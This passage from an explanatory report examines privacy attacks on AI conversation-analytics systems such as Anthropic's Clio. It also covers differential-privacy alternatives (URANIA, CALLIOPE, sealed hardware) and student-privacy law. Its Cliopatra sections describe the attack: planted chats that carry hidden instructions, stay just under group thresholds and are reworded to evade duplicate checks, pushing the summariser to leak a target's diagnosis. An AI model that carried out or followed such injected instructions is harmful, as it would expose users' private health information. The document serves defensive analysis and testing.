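The auditors linked one theme to an open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach and removed no themes, because the link did not point to a person, small group or organisation. Anthropic thinks a private tool is very unlikely to surface in the same way, since many unrelated users would have to be using it.

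Even so, Anthropic plans to try the auditors' linking method on its own future releases. After the audit, it also promised less distinctive wording in the descriptions and a higher minimum number of users. The first change might weaken Cliopatra, which depends on details passing through intact. The second would make the attack more expensive, though the attacker could still fill the group.

Clio requires a minimum number of separate accounts as well as chats for each group, but the researchers' copy counted only chats. An attacker on the real system might therefore need dozens of accounts to reach the minimum, while the experiment needed only dozens of chats.

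Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. They point out that Anthropic now publishes themes and lets outside researchers design studies, which gives the researchers or their acquaintances a reason and an opportunity to plant chats. When Anthropic (2026) announced the pilot, it said it hoped to expand the programme. The company's threat model covers outsiders who plant chats and researchers who design malicious studies, but not researchers who plant chats. Such a researcher would know the question in advance and might guess which dates the study would cover. For the study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic chose a period that spanned the release of a new Claude model.

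They also argue that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on it being impractical to insert many conversations, perhaps millions, and that malicious users routinely do this. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a campaign by people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba to train its models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

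This shows that volume alone does not stop a determined organisation. It is less clear that anyone would make that much effort to learn one person's diagnosis. Alibaba got something useful from every reply, whereas someone planting chats gets nothing unless the target's chat is in the sample. Anthropic also noticed the campaign, though only after it had grown very large.

In *Research highlight*, a blog post on Cliopatra, the privacy consultant Ted takes a position between the two. He calls Cliopatra a clever version of an attack researchers have known about for decades, and criticises Anthropic's 2024 paper for overlooking it. But he says Clio might not need a mathematical guarantee in practice, because Anthropic took samples and did not publish the data. Since August, only the first reason still applies to the pilot studies.

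On the evidence so far, Cliopatra poses little risk to an ordinary Claude user. That protection comes from the size of Clio's sample and the secrecy of its timing, so a vendor that copied Clio's steps without a similar sample size and secrecy would not give its users the same protection.

### The same attack in a school

Annamalai and colleagues did not test their attack on a school system, so any estimate of how well it would work in one is an inference. Most of the conditions there favour the attacker.

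The fictional school has 1,000 chats in groups averaging 50, the same as the team's smallest experiment. In that experiment, the attacker could read the diseases of 26 out of 100 patients from Claude's themes. Pupils' chats may be more alike than WildChat's, so a target's chat would have more real chats similar to it, making the attack harder.

A school dashboard also usually covers every chat rather than a sample, so if Oksana has written to the chatbot about her mother, her chat would be in the data. An attacker could plant exactly one chat fewer than the minimum without having to guess how many would be sampled. The reporting period is also known, since the dashboard updates every week or every term. An attacker who failed one week could reword the chats and try again the next.

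Classmates also know far more than one symptom. In the experiments, success rose as the attacker learned more symptoms, and with Qwen models it approached 100%. A classmate who knows Oksana's age, that she recently moved and that her mother is ill could plant chats that match all three details to find out which illness it is. This would work only if the first model named the illness in the facet, rather than writing only "a chronic illness". In the researchers' test, Claude left the illness in about half the time.

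Schools have an advantage because each account belongs to a named pupil, so nobody can open thousands. If a theme is reported only when ten different pupils raise it, nine would have to conspire to expose the tenth, and staff could trace the planted chats to their authors. A threshold of ten chats would remove this protection, because one pupil could write nine of them in an evening.

The attacker must also see the themes. Pupils normally can't open the dashboard, but a report to governors might reach them through a parent. A teacher who can already read the transcripts doesn't need the attack.

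Systems that use fixed labels are less exposed, because a hidden command cannot make a classifier output a disease that isn't on its list. But Annamalai and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that planted chats could still push a rare label past a minimum such as OpenAI's 100 users, letting an attacker compare counts as before.

Pupils could also plant chats to create a false theme. Anthropic treats attempts to skew a study as a threat to research accuracy, not to privacy. In a school, ten pupils could agree to ask the chatbot what to do about "the new girl who steals from lockers". If the counsellor's screen then showed a theme about thefts by a new pupil, Oksana would be suspected of something that never happened.

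### What would have to be tested

A vendor could find out how exposed its dashboard is without using any child's chats, by inventing a school of pupils and having testers attack one of them. The test would need to match the real product in several ways:

- It should use the vendor's own models, prompts and minimum group size. Nine copies among 1,000 chats may be too few to form a group of their own, and k-means might absorb them into a larger one.
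- It should include every chat and run over several reporting periods, so that the attacker can learn from earlier attempts.
- The attacker should know what a classmate knows, and the vendor should compare the result with what that classmate would have guessed without the dashboard.
- Real counsellors or school leaders should read the disguised themes, to see whether they notice anything odd.
- The vendor should switch on each defence separately, including a minimum number of pupils, the removal of near-identical chats and a filter for hidden instructions. Annamalai and colleagues varied the wording of their planted chats to get past a check for duplicates, so that check should face reworded copies too.

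Anthropic could run the missing test on its own system in a similar way. Auditors would write the target's chat and the planted ones themselves, so no real user would be at risk. They would use ordinary consumer accounts during a sampling period they knew in advance. The sample would probably miss the target's chat, so Anthropic would need to repeat the test with that chat deliberately included. The difference between the two results would show how much of the protection comes from sampling and how much from the rest of the system.

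## Differential privacy and sealed processing

Cliopatra works because one person's chat can put a disease into a theme that would otherwise not mention it. Thresholds, redaction and auditing models make such leaks less likely, but they do not limit how much a single chat can change a release. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the software that produces the release, and it sets a limit that holds no matter what the reader already knows or how many chats an attacker has planted.

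### What the formula means

The software has to add randomness, so two runs on the same chats may give different results. Let D be the school's data and D′ the same data without Oksana. Software M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

> Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

In words, the probability of any result with Oksana's data is at most e^ε times its probability without her data, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, and for every other pupil in Oksana's place. Here e is about 2.72, and ε is the privacy budget. A budget of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, a budget of 1 about 2.7, and a budget of 10 about 22,000.

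The usual way to meet the condition for a count is to add Laplace noise, a random amount that tends to be close to zero. With ε = 1, each extra unit away from zero makes an amount about 2.7 times less likely. Suppose a reader knows who two of the three Year 9 pupils are and wonders only whether Oksana is the third. The true count is 3 if she is and 2 if she isn't.

| Count on the dashboard | Chance if the true count is 3 | Chance if the true count is 2 |
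|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 4% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 4% |

Before rounding, the two chances in every row differ by a factor of exactly e. If the reader starts with a one-in-eight suspicion of Oksana, a noisy 3 raises it to 28% and a noisy 2 lowers it to 5%. No result can move it further in either direction, whereas an exact count of 3 would have confirmed it. With a budget of 5, the suspicion could rise to about 95%.

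The calculation assumes that nothing about anyone else's chats can be inferred from Oksana's. If she had a twin in her year who always had the same worries, the count would change by 2, and the factor for the pair would be e², or about 7.4.

The allowance δ has to be tiny, and researchers often set it to one in a million or less. Software that had a 1% chance of publishing each pupil's full chats would satisfy the formula with δ = 0.01, but in a school of 96 pupils it would expose about one pupil per release on average. Simple counts with added noise don't need a δ.

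### How the budget runs out

Every release about the same pupils uses up some of the budget, and the amounts add up, a rule called composition. If the school publishes the Year 9 count this week with ε = 1 and again next week with ε = 1, the total is 2. A dashboard can easily exceed the budget if it draws fresh noise whenever the page loads, because a governor could reload it 100 times, average the results and get the true count. The software must draw the noise once and store it.

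Each pupil belongs to only one year group, so the school can publish all four year-group counts with a total privacy budget of 1. Working from the noisy counts uses no more of the budget, so the school can then change a −1 to 0, add up the four counts or have a language model describe them.

The guarantee also depends on whether D′ leaves out one chat or all of one person's chats. Many systems protect only a single chat. At the fictional school, 96 pupils wrote 1,000 chats in a term, about ten each. A privacy budget of 1 per chat is therefore a budget of about 10 for a typical pupil, and more for one who writes every night. A school can avoid this by counting each pupil once, however many chats the pupil wrote.

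### URANIA, step by step

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses differential privacy to do the same job as Clio. As in Clio, a model first summarises each chat, then a program turns the summary into an embedding.

URANIA then groups the embeddings with a version of k-means that adds noise. This step publishes only the centre of each group. The list of which chat belongs to which group stays inside the system, because publishing it would expose individual chats.

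Next, URANIA counts the chats in each group, adds noise to the counts, and skips any group whose noisy count falls below a threshold. An attacker who plants one chat fewer than the threshold can no longer be sure that the target's chat made the theme appear, because the noise could have raised the count enough.

For each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the theme from those keywords. It receives no chats or summaries, so a hidden command in a planted chat cannot reach it.

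If the list contains "sleep", "school" and "family", Oksana's chat can add only those words. The list has no entry for a girl who moved from Kharkiv in January, so the theme can't describe her.

The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for grouping, group sizes and keywords. The keyword budget counts only once because each chat belongs to one group. Writing the theme uses no budget. The list of keywords uses none either if it comes from public conversations, but it needs its own budget if the system builds it from the users' own chats.

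URANIA's differential privacy guarantee applies to each chat rather than to each user. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, write that URANIA selects only keywords common to multiple users. The guarantee is weaker than that, because one user with many chats on a subject could push a keyword to the top.

### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues ran URANIA on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio without noise also appeared in URANIA's themes. The totals below include a privacy budget of 1 for group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

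| Grouping budget | Keyword budget | Total budget | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest noisy setting to about 300 at the tightest. As the noise grows, some centre points land far from any real chats and attract none. Between the two loosest settings, the number of themes fell by only 11% but topic overlap fell by 36%, so the noise may remove some kinds of conversation entirely. The tightest setting, which the researchers label "high privacy", has a budget of 5, which could raise a reader's suspicion of Oksana from 12.5% to about 95%.

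The themes also became vaguer, and sometimes wrong. One user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A similar mistake would hide Oksana's language but also mislead the counsellor.

Language models that compared the two sets of themes preferred URANIA's set 62–70% of the time. That is weak evidence of quality, because another model scored both systems below 1.4 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the lost detail.

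The keyword step would work badly in a small school. With a keyword budget of 1, the noise on each keyword has a standard deviation of about 7, and across 200 keywords the largest noise value is typically about 25. Oksana's group has only 40 chats, so a word that appeared in none of them could easily rank above a word that appeared in half. The theme for a group about tiredness might then mention bullying or drugs. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds a program that rejects any summary that goes beyond the noisy figures. This stops the model from inventing things, but it can't detect a false figure that came from the noise.

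### Cliopatra against URANIA

Liu and colleagues tested the privacy of their system, URANIA, with a simple attack. They made 100 synthetic chats, one of them about a sensitive health matter, and ran the system 200 times, half of them without that chat. A program then tried to tell from the themes whether the chat had been included. It scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the unprotected system, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack barely worked against either system, so it is weak evidence of how they differ, though Knop and Liu present the result as evidence that URANIA's protection is significantly stronger.

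Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test, using Cliopatra against a version of URANIA that they had deliberately made easy to attack. It had no minimum group size, and its keyword list included every age, sex and disease in the test. The table shows how often the attacker was correct when naming a disease.

| System | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URANIA, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |
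| URANIA, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a group that contains only planted chats and the target's, the target's disease has a count of 1 and the other 46 diseases have counts of 0. The noise can push any of those 46 above the target's disease, so an attacker who reads "diabetes" in a theme can no longer be certain that the target mentioned it.

These budgets are far too large for the formula to guarantee anything useful, since e^25 is about 72 billion. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose such values mainly to compare URANIA with Clio's auditing model. With Qwen and a budget of 50, the attacker was right every time, so a vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε has promised very little. At a budget of 1, the mathematics guarantees protection without any need for an experiment, provided the software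 is correct. Peter Kairouz, one of the researchers behind Cliopatra, also helped to develop URANIA, which doesn't affect the theorem but might have influenced the choice of comparison.

### What a school of 96 can publish

If the school gives each pupil a privacy budget of 1 for the whole year and counts pupils rather than chats, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 times the number of published figures that one pupil can affect.

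If the school publishes one label once, such as "wellbeing" for each year group, the noise is about 1.4. Year 9's count of 3 will appear as a number from 0 to 6 about 97% of the time. The counsellor can see that Year 9 is well below Year 8, which has 15, but can't tell whether Year 7's count of 12 is really higher than Year 10's 11.

If each pupil can appear in five themes, the noise rises to about 7, more than twice the Year 9 count. If the school publishes one label every week for 36 weeks, each release gets 1/36 of the budget and the noise is about 51, which is more than the 41 pupils in the whole school with "wellbeing" chats. Even if the weekly counts matched the counts for the term, the dashboard would put Year 9 above Year 8 about 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

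The table shows how much merging each kind of report would need. A figure counts as usable if the noise stays within a fifth of the true count 19 times out of 20. The last column assumes that one pupil in ten has the label or theme.

| What the school publishes on a yearly budget of 1 | Noise (standard deviation) | Smallest usable count | Pupils needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, once a year | 1.4 | 15 | 150 |
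| One label, every term | 4.2 | 45 | 450 |
| Five themes, once a year | 7.1 | 75 | 750 |
| Five themes, every term | 21 | 225 | 2,250 |
| One label, every week | 51 | 540 | 5,400 |
| Five themes, every week | 255 | 2,700 | 27,000 |

The fictional school can therefore publish a very common label once a year for the whole school, and rough figures for its year groups. Eight schools of the same size could together publish five themes a year, and a weekly report on five themes would need about 280 such schools. The average district in Securly's data has about 133 pupils and could publish little more than the fictional school. Securly's data covered 193,603 pupils in total, so the company could publish weekly national figures.

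Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, can be smaller than Laplace noise when each pupil can affect many figures. Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of those figures, but Gaussian noise grows only with its square root. By Razeghi's formula, with δ at one in a million, Gaussian noise would reduce the noise on the weekly five-theme report from 255 to about 71, and the number of pupils needed from 27,000 to about 7,000. For a single count, Gaussian noise would be larger than Laplace noise, at about 5 instead of 1.4.

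The school could also raise the privacy budget. At ε = 5, the noise and the number of pupils needed both fall to a fifth, but the reader's suspicion of Oksana can rise to 95%.

It is better to add noise once to each of the 16 smallest groups, such as "Year 9 girls with language support", and add those groups up to produce the governor's 45 views by year, sex and language support. The noise is then 1.4 for the smallest groups, 2.8 for a year group and 5.7 for the whole school. If the software added separate noise to each view, the noise would be about 11, because each pupil affects eight views. The governor can still subtract one view from another to isolate Oksana, but will get only a noisy figure for her.

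### Limiting how much one pupil counts

Limiting each pupil's influence also reduces the noise. Razeghi gives every user one vote, which the software splits across the themes in that user's texts. The noise stays at about 1.4 however many themes there are, but a pupil with five worries adds only a fifth of a vote to each. Three such pupils would add 0.6 to a theme, too little to detect above the noise. A school could instead count each pupil in at most three weeks of the year, but a child who wrote about self-harm every week would then be missing from most of the reports.

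Choosing the limit can also leak information. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a Google system that can set limits automatically from the data, so that about 83% of contributions fit under them. They show why this step needs noise as well. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice appears only in the category "normal" or also in "embarrassing". The attacker plants 82 records that are each in one category and 17 that are in both. Alice's record is then the 83rd of 100 when ranked by number of categories, so the limit will be 1 if she appears only in "normal" and 2 if she appears in both.

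### Topics that nobody listed

Fixed labels suit differential privacy because noise only has to be added to the counts. Discovering an unexpected topic, such as a new online dare, is harder because, if only one person mentioned it, the topic's name could expose them.

The standard solution is to publish a keyword only if its noisy count passes a high threshold. The formula in Liu and colleagues' appendix gives a threshold of 66 for a privacy budget of 1, five keywords per pupil and a δ of one in a million. A word shared by 41 of the school's 96 pupils would pass about three times in 1,000. If each pupil could contribute only one keyword, the threshold would fall to 14, which would still hide a dare that six pupils were discussing.

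*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), Google's successor to URANIA, no longer uses embeddings. It counts keywords across the whole collection and has a model propose topics from those that pass the threshold. Another model call then sorts the chats into the topics, and the process repeats within each topic. In tests on six public collections, with privacy budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10, URANIA's results deteriorated quickly as the budget shrank, while CALLIOPE produced broader topics. CALLIOPE's advantage is more convincing because URANIA's total budget was twice the stated one. But the smallest collection had about 13,000 texts, and the guarantee again covers individual texts rather than people.

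If no keyword passes, CALLIOPE's model proposes topics from its general knowledge. A small school would then receive a sensible list of things teenagers might ask a chatbot, but none of it would be based on its own pupils' conversations.

Razeghi avoids the problem by fixing the list of themes beforehand. In tests on 2,000 to 5,000 complaints or reviews with a privacy budget of 1, the noisy top ten themes kept most of the content of the true top ten. Razeghi also planted an artificial theme in the data, and it rarely reached the report when only a few texts mentioned it. This follows from the mathematics of differential privacy, so the counsellor's report will usually leave out a problem that only three children have.

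### Keeping the chats from the operator

Differential privacy limits what a release reveals, but the company that runs URANIA or CALLIOPE still holds every chat. Sealed processing addresses that problem by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where data stays encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware also produces a signed proof, called an attestation, of which program it has loaded.

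Google combines the two methods in a system that Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe as "provably private insights". It runs on data from Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones, for users who have opted in. It works in five steps:

1. The phone checks that the service holding the encryption keys runs published code in sealed hardware.
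2. The phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with a list of the programs that may process them.
3. The key service gives the decryption keys only to those programs, and only if they too run in sealed hardware.
4. Inside, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a category.
5. The software adds up the categories, adds noise and releases only the noisy totals to Google.

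In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon gives the example of a voice note containing a client's name, policy number, phone number and address. The model reduces it to the category "Reminder". The software releases noisy counts for common categories and withholds a rare one, labelled "Alien encounter" on Tandon's slide.

The noise protects people whatever the model does. If an analyst instead asked the model "Is this the girl who moved from Kharkiv?", Oksana's transcript could add only a limited amount to one total, and the noise would hide that amount. The key service also records how often the software has used each upload, so nobody can repeat the question until the noise averages out. An operator who tried to wipe that record would also destroy the decryption keys.

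Lagzdin and Ramage give a privacy budget (ε) of 1 per user for their published chart of Recorder topics. Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately, so the guarantee covers a person only if their phone sends everything for the period in one upload. Google was working on a way to combine several uploads from one person. Budgets still add up over time. If Google published a weekly chart with ε = 1, someone who contributed every week would have a total ε of 52 after a year.

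### What sealed hardware leaves to trust

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology behind Google's system, points out that an attestation proves which program the hardware loaded, but not that the program is correct. Google publishes its code so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Users must also trust AMD to have built the chip without a back door and to keep its root keys safe.

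Sealed processing relies on hardware that can be compromised. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors. Other attacks require physical access to the machine, which an operator that owns the data centre already has. Cheu and colleagues report that their system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run. In 2026, Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* announced a design that adds cryptographic protection to the hardware, to reduce reliance on any one company or chip.

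A school vendor could use this approach to produce its counts. The pupil's browser would encrypt each chat, and the vendor's staff would receive only noisy totals. Sealed processing protects chats only if nobody outside the hardware has another way to read them, so Securly and Lightspeed could not do this with their present products, which let teachers or administrators read what pupils write.

### A true fact about the whole group

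Suppose the vendor correctly seals the chats, counts each child once and publishes, at ε = 1, the number of pupils in the newcomers' lunch group who have had chats about "immigration worries". If all 11 children in the group have had such chats, the dashboard will show 10, 11 or 12 in about 80% of cases.

The figure would probably look much the same without Oksana's chats, so the release meets the definition of differential privacy. It still exposes the whole group, because the noise hides only whether a particular child contributed.

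To hide the fact about the group, the noise would have to cover all 11 children at once. Its standard deviation would be about 16, which makes the figure useless for a group of 11. The school would do better not to publish that topic for that group. It has to make that decision itself, because the software cannot identify which facts would harm the children.

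## When the law treats a summary as identifiable

Privacy laws mostly apply only to information about an identifiable person, so a school can publish an anonymous summary and keep it indefinitely. If the summary identifies a pupil, the school needs a legal reason to share it, and the pupil or a parent may have a right to see it. American, EU and British rules differ on what makes someone identifiable, so the same summary can be anonymous in one country and personal data in another.

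Suppose the vendor splits the school's tiredness theme by year group, and this appears under Year 9:

> **Staying awake in lessons.** Pupils asked how to cope with tiredness. Some had recently moved from abroad, and some were caring for a parent.

Oksana is the only Year 9 pupil who moved from abroad this year, and everyone in the school knows it. Only her tutor and one friend know that she looks after her mother.

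### The American test for school records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 limits what schools that receive federal money may disclose from education records without a parent's consent. Education records are records directly related to a student that the school, or a company acting for it, keeps. They would include the transcript of Oksana's chat stored on a vendor's server and any summary filed under her name.

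The current definition of personally identifiable information, in eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?*, covers names, addresses, student numbers and details such as place of birth. It also covers anything else that would let a reasonable person in the school community who has no "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances" identify the student with reasonable certainty.

The Education Department explained that last condition in the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal. If people at a school generally know that one pupil is HIV-positive, the school may not reveal that it suspended its only HIV-positive pupil. If this isn't generally known, the school may release the same fact, even though anyone who does know will learn that the pupil was suspended.

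Oksana's move from abroad is common knowledge at her school, like the illness that everybody knows about. Any classmate who reads the theme can tell that she asked a chatbot about exhaustion, so an American school could not publish it. If the model had mentioned only pupils "caring for a parent", the school probably could. Her tutor and her friend would still recognise her, and might learn for the first time that she had confided in a chatbot, but FERPA's test excludes them because they have personal knowledge of her circumstances.

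The regulation doesn't specify how many people must know a fact before it counts as generally known. Everyone in Oksana's physics class, at most a quarter of the school, saw her fall asleep. A cautious school would assume that the rest of the school has heard.

The test protects pupils from readers inside the school as well as outside it. In another of the Department's examples, people at a high school know which student brought a gun to class, but the town doesn't. The district may not announce that it suspended a student for this, because people at the school could identify the student. A report for a public board meeting therefore has to prevent readers who know the pupils from identifying them, even if most of the audience doesn't know them.

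### Releasing records without names

A second rule, at 34 CFR 99.31(b), lets a school, or a company that received the records, release information without consent once it has removed everything personally identifiable. Whoever releases the information must first make a "reasonable determination" that it doesn't identify a student, "whether through single or multiple releases", taking into account other reasonably available information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

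The words about multiple releases matter for dashboards. The Department describes a school that publishes three tables. One shows a single Hispanic girl in the final year who takes special education classes. The others show that the one Hispanic girl who failed to graduate was in those classes and was learning English. Many people at the school could combine these seemingly harmless tables and identify her. The Department adds that the risk grows with everything already released, including student directories.

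The Department declined to set a minimum group size or to adopt a list, like the one in the federal health privacy rule, of details whose removal would always be enough to de-identify data. Each school or state has to analyse its own data, which helps explain why the states' suppression rules vary so much.

Schools need to de-identify records only when they share them with people who have no right to see the names. Staff with a legitimate educational interest can see named records without parental consent. Vendors can receive records under the same exception, but EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure* lists conditions, including that the school must have direct control over the vendor. A counsellor could therefore read Oksana's whole transcript, but the school could not print the theme in its newsletter. Internal files can also leave the school through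 a public records request, as happened in Vancouver, Washington.

FERPA also restricts what schools can release to people who already know whom they are asking about. In the Department's example, a reporter hears that a political candidate plagiarised as a student, and asks for the disciplinary records of everyone punished for plagiarism in the candidate's graduation year. The university may not release them, even with the names removed. A governor who filters a dashboard to Year 9 girls with language support makes an almost equally specific request, but sees the result before anyone at the school has considered the request.

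### American children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies rather than schools. It covers online services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators know they are collecting such a child's personal information. If the fictional school were in the United States, the law would protect the 11- and 12-year-olds in Year 7 but not Oksana, who is 13.

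The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. It must also have a written security programme and a written retention policy, and may not keep children's information indefinitely. The Commission did not adopt its proposed exception for schools. Companies still rely on its older guidance, which lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

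Under COPPA, facts about a child count as personal information when the company combines them with an identifier, such as a name, an email address or an account number that can be used to recognise the child over time. A facet stored beside a Year 7 pupil's account number meets that definition. A theme that the company has separated from all accounts probably doesn't meet it, even if every classmate can tell who it describes.

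### Anonymous for one holder, personal for another

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft on how to tell when data falls outside that definition. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. The only person in a black suit walking a dog is identifiable, even on a street with many people in suits and many people with dogs. So is "the new girl" in Year 9.

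The draft follows a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key that matched codes to people. The Court held that such data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for one that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

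Even so, the SRB had a duty to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments. William Fry, an Irish law firm, explains that this duty depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. A school that sends coded chats to a vendor would likewise have to tell pupils about the vendor when they start using the chatbot.

According to the Federal Register, if a teacher posts grades under codes that only the teacher and each student know, the codes are not personally identifiable under FERPA, the US student privacy law. Under the GDPR, the same list would be personal data for the teacher.

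The Year 9 theme is usually personal data for the vendor too, although the SRB ruling might suggest that it is anonymous for a vendor without the school's register. When one organisation processes data on behalf of another, the EDPB judges the data from the position of the one in charge. Here that is the school, which decides what the dashboard is for and can recognise Oksana. If the vendor's position were used instead, schools could escape the rules by outsourcing the work.

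An independent recipient is judged on its own position. The table applies the draft to several holders of the Year 9 theme.

| Holder | What the holder can find out | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| School | Has the register and the chats | Personal data |
| Vendor working for the school | Has no register, but the school's position counts | Personal data |
| University researching themes from hundreds of unnamed schools | Cannot tell which school the theme came from | Anonymous |
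| Governor with a child at the school | Can ask the child who is new in Year 9 | Personal data |
| Newspaper that receives a report naming the school | Can ask local people | Personal data |

If the university is likely to pass the theme to somebody who could recognise Oksana, the theme becomes personal data for both the university and the recipient.

### The EDPB's three criteria

The draft gives three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. If the data meets all of them, the holder can safely treat it as anonymous. If it fails one, the holder has to investigate whether the failure would let anyone single out a person.

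**No record isolation** means that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. Oksana's facet fails this test because it describes a newcomer who spends her nights checking on her mother. The theme does better because it mentions newcomers and carers separately, so a stranger wouldn't know that one girl is both.

**No linkage** means that nobody can match a record to another record about the same person. Anyone with the school register could match Oksana's facet to her joining date. The EDPB applies no linkage mainly to records about individuals, and deals with similar attacks on group figures under the third criterion.

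**No inference** means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on this data rather than on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour may infer that Connor likes green, but that is only a guess from a fact about people in general. The Year 9 theme fails this test because a classmate who reads it learns that the new girl has asked a chatbot how to stay awake.

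If it isn't clear whether a conclusion depends on someone's data, the EDPB suggests producing the results again without that person's records and comparing the two. The same comparison defines differential privacy. Without Oksana's chat, nothing in the data would have led the model to mention a move from abroad.

That comparison would miss the harm to the newcomers' lunch group, because removing one child's chats barely changes the figure. But the draft has a closer example, in which a company runs an "anonymous" survey and tells a line manager how many people in the team chose each answer. If everyone took part and nobody scored the company's culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of it. The EDPB treats those totals as information about each member. By that reasoning, the lunch group's count of 11 out of 11 is personal data about every child in it.

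A conclusion about a person must be reliable enough for somebody to treat them differently, but it doesn't have to be certain. The Year 9 count of 3 is probably anonymous to a governor who knows nothing else, because it gives each pupil a one-in-eight chance of being included. The same count would be personal data in Maya's hands, because she can work out who all three pupils are.

### Two ways to apply the criteria

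Under the EDPB's contextual approach, a school lists everyone who might realistically obtain the data and works out what each could discover. Under the simplified approach, the school ignores differences between these people, and the data fails the test if any available method would identify someone. The simplified approach is easier and more cautious, but only the contextual approach reflects the full legal standard. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and using the contextual one to examine any problems that appear.

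The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes journalists, rogue employees, friends, colleagues and neighbours. Unlike under FERPA, a friend's private knowledge therefore counts if the friend is likely to receive the data or to help someone who has it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with a table of diagnoses leaves people who know the patients out of its assessment, because it judges them extremely unlikely to see the table, even after a leak. A school could hardly leave out people who know the pupils, because its dashboard is for them.

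The school also could not rely on staff having no wish to identify anybody. The EDPB warns against using "lack of motivation" as a factor, since people also identify others by accident. It counts reading a document as a possible means of identification, and the tutor could recognise Oksana just by reading the summary. A contract that forbids staff to identify pupils would help only alongside technical measures.

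If one theme out of 20 identifies a pupil, the EDPB would treat the whole report as containing personal data unless the school handles that theme separately. The law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, puts more emphasis on judging each record individually. Either way, the school could remove Oksana's theme and then check whether the other 19 are safe to publish.

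### The draft after the consultation

The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026. The three criteria are not yet settled guidance, because the EDPB still has to consider those comments and adopt a final version. Sidley notes that much of an EDPB draft usually remains after consultation. The principle that anonymity depends on who holds the data should remain in any case, because it comes from the Court.

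EU lawmakers could still change the definition of personal data itself. The European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The member states want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Marina Kaljurand, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, also opposes changing it, according to Tar's July report, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). The Council and Parliament have yet to agree a final text.

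### Britain's motivated intruder

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* argues that the new draft brings the EDPB somewhat closer to the position of the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

The Commissioner's guidance recommends testing data against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no knowledge but wants to identify someone. The intruder can search the internet, libraries and public records and ask people questions, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and does not commit crimes. Anthropic assumes a similar outsider when it tests its published themes.

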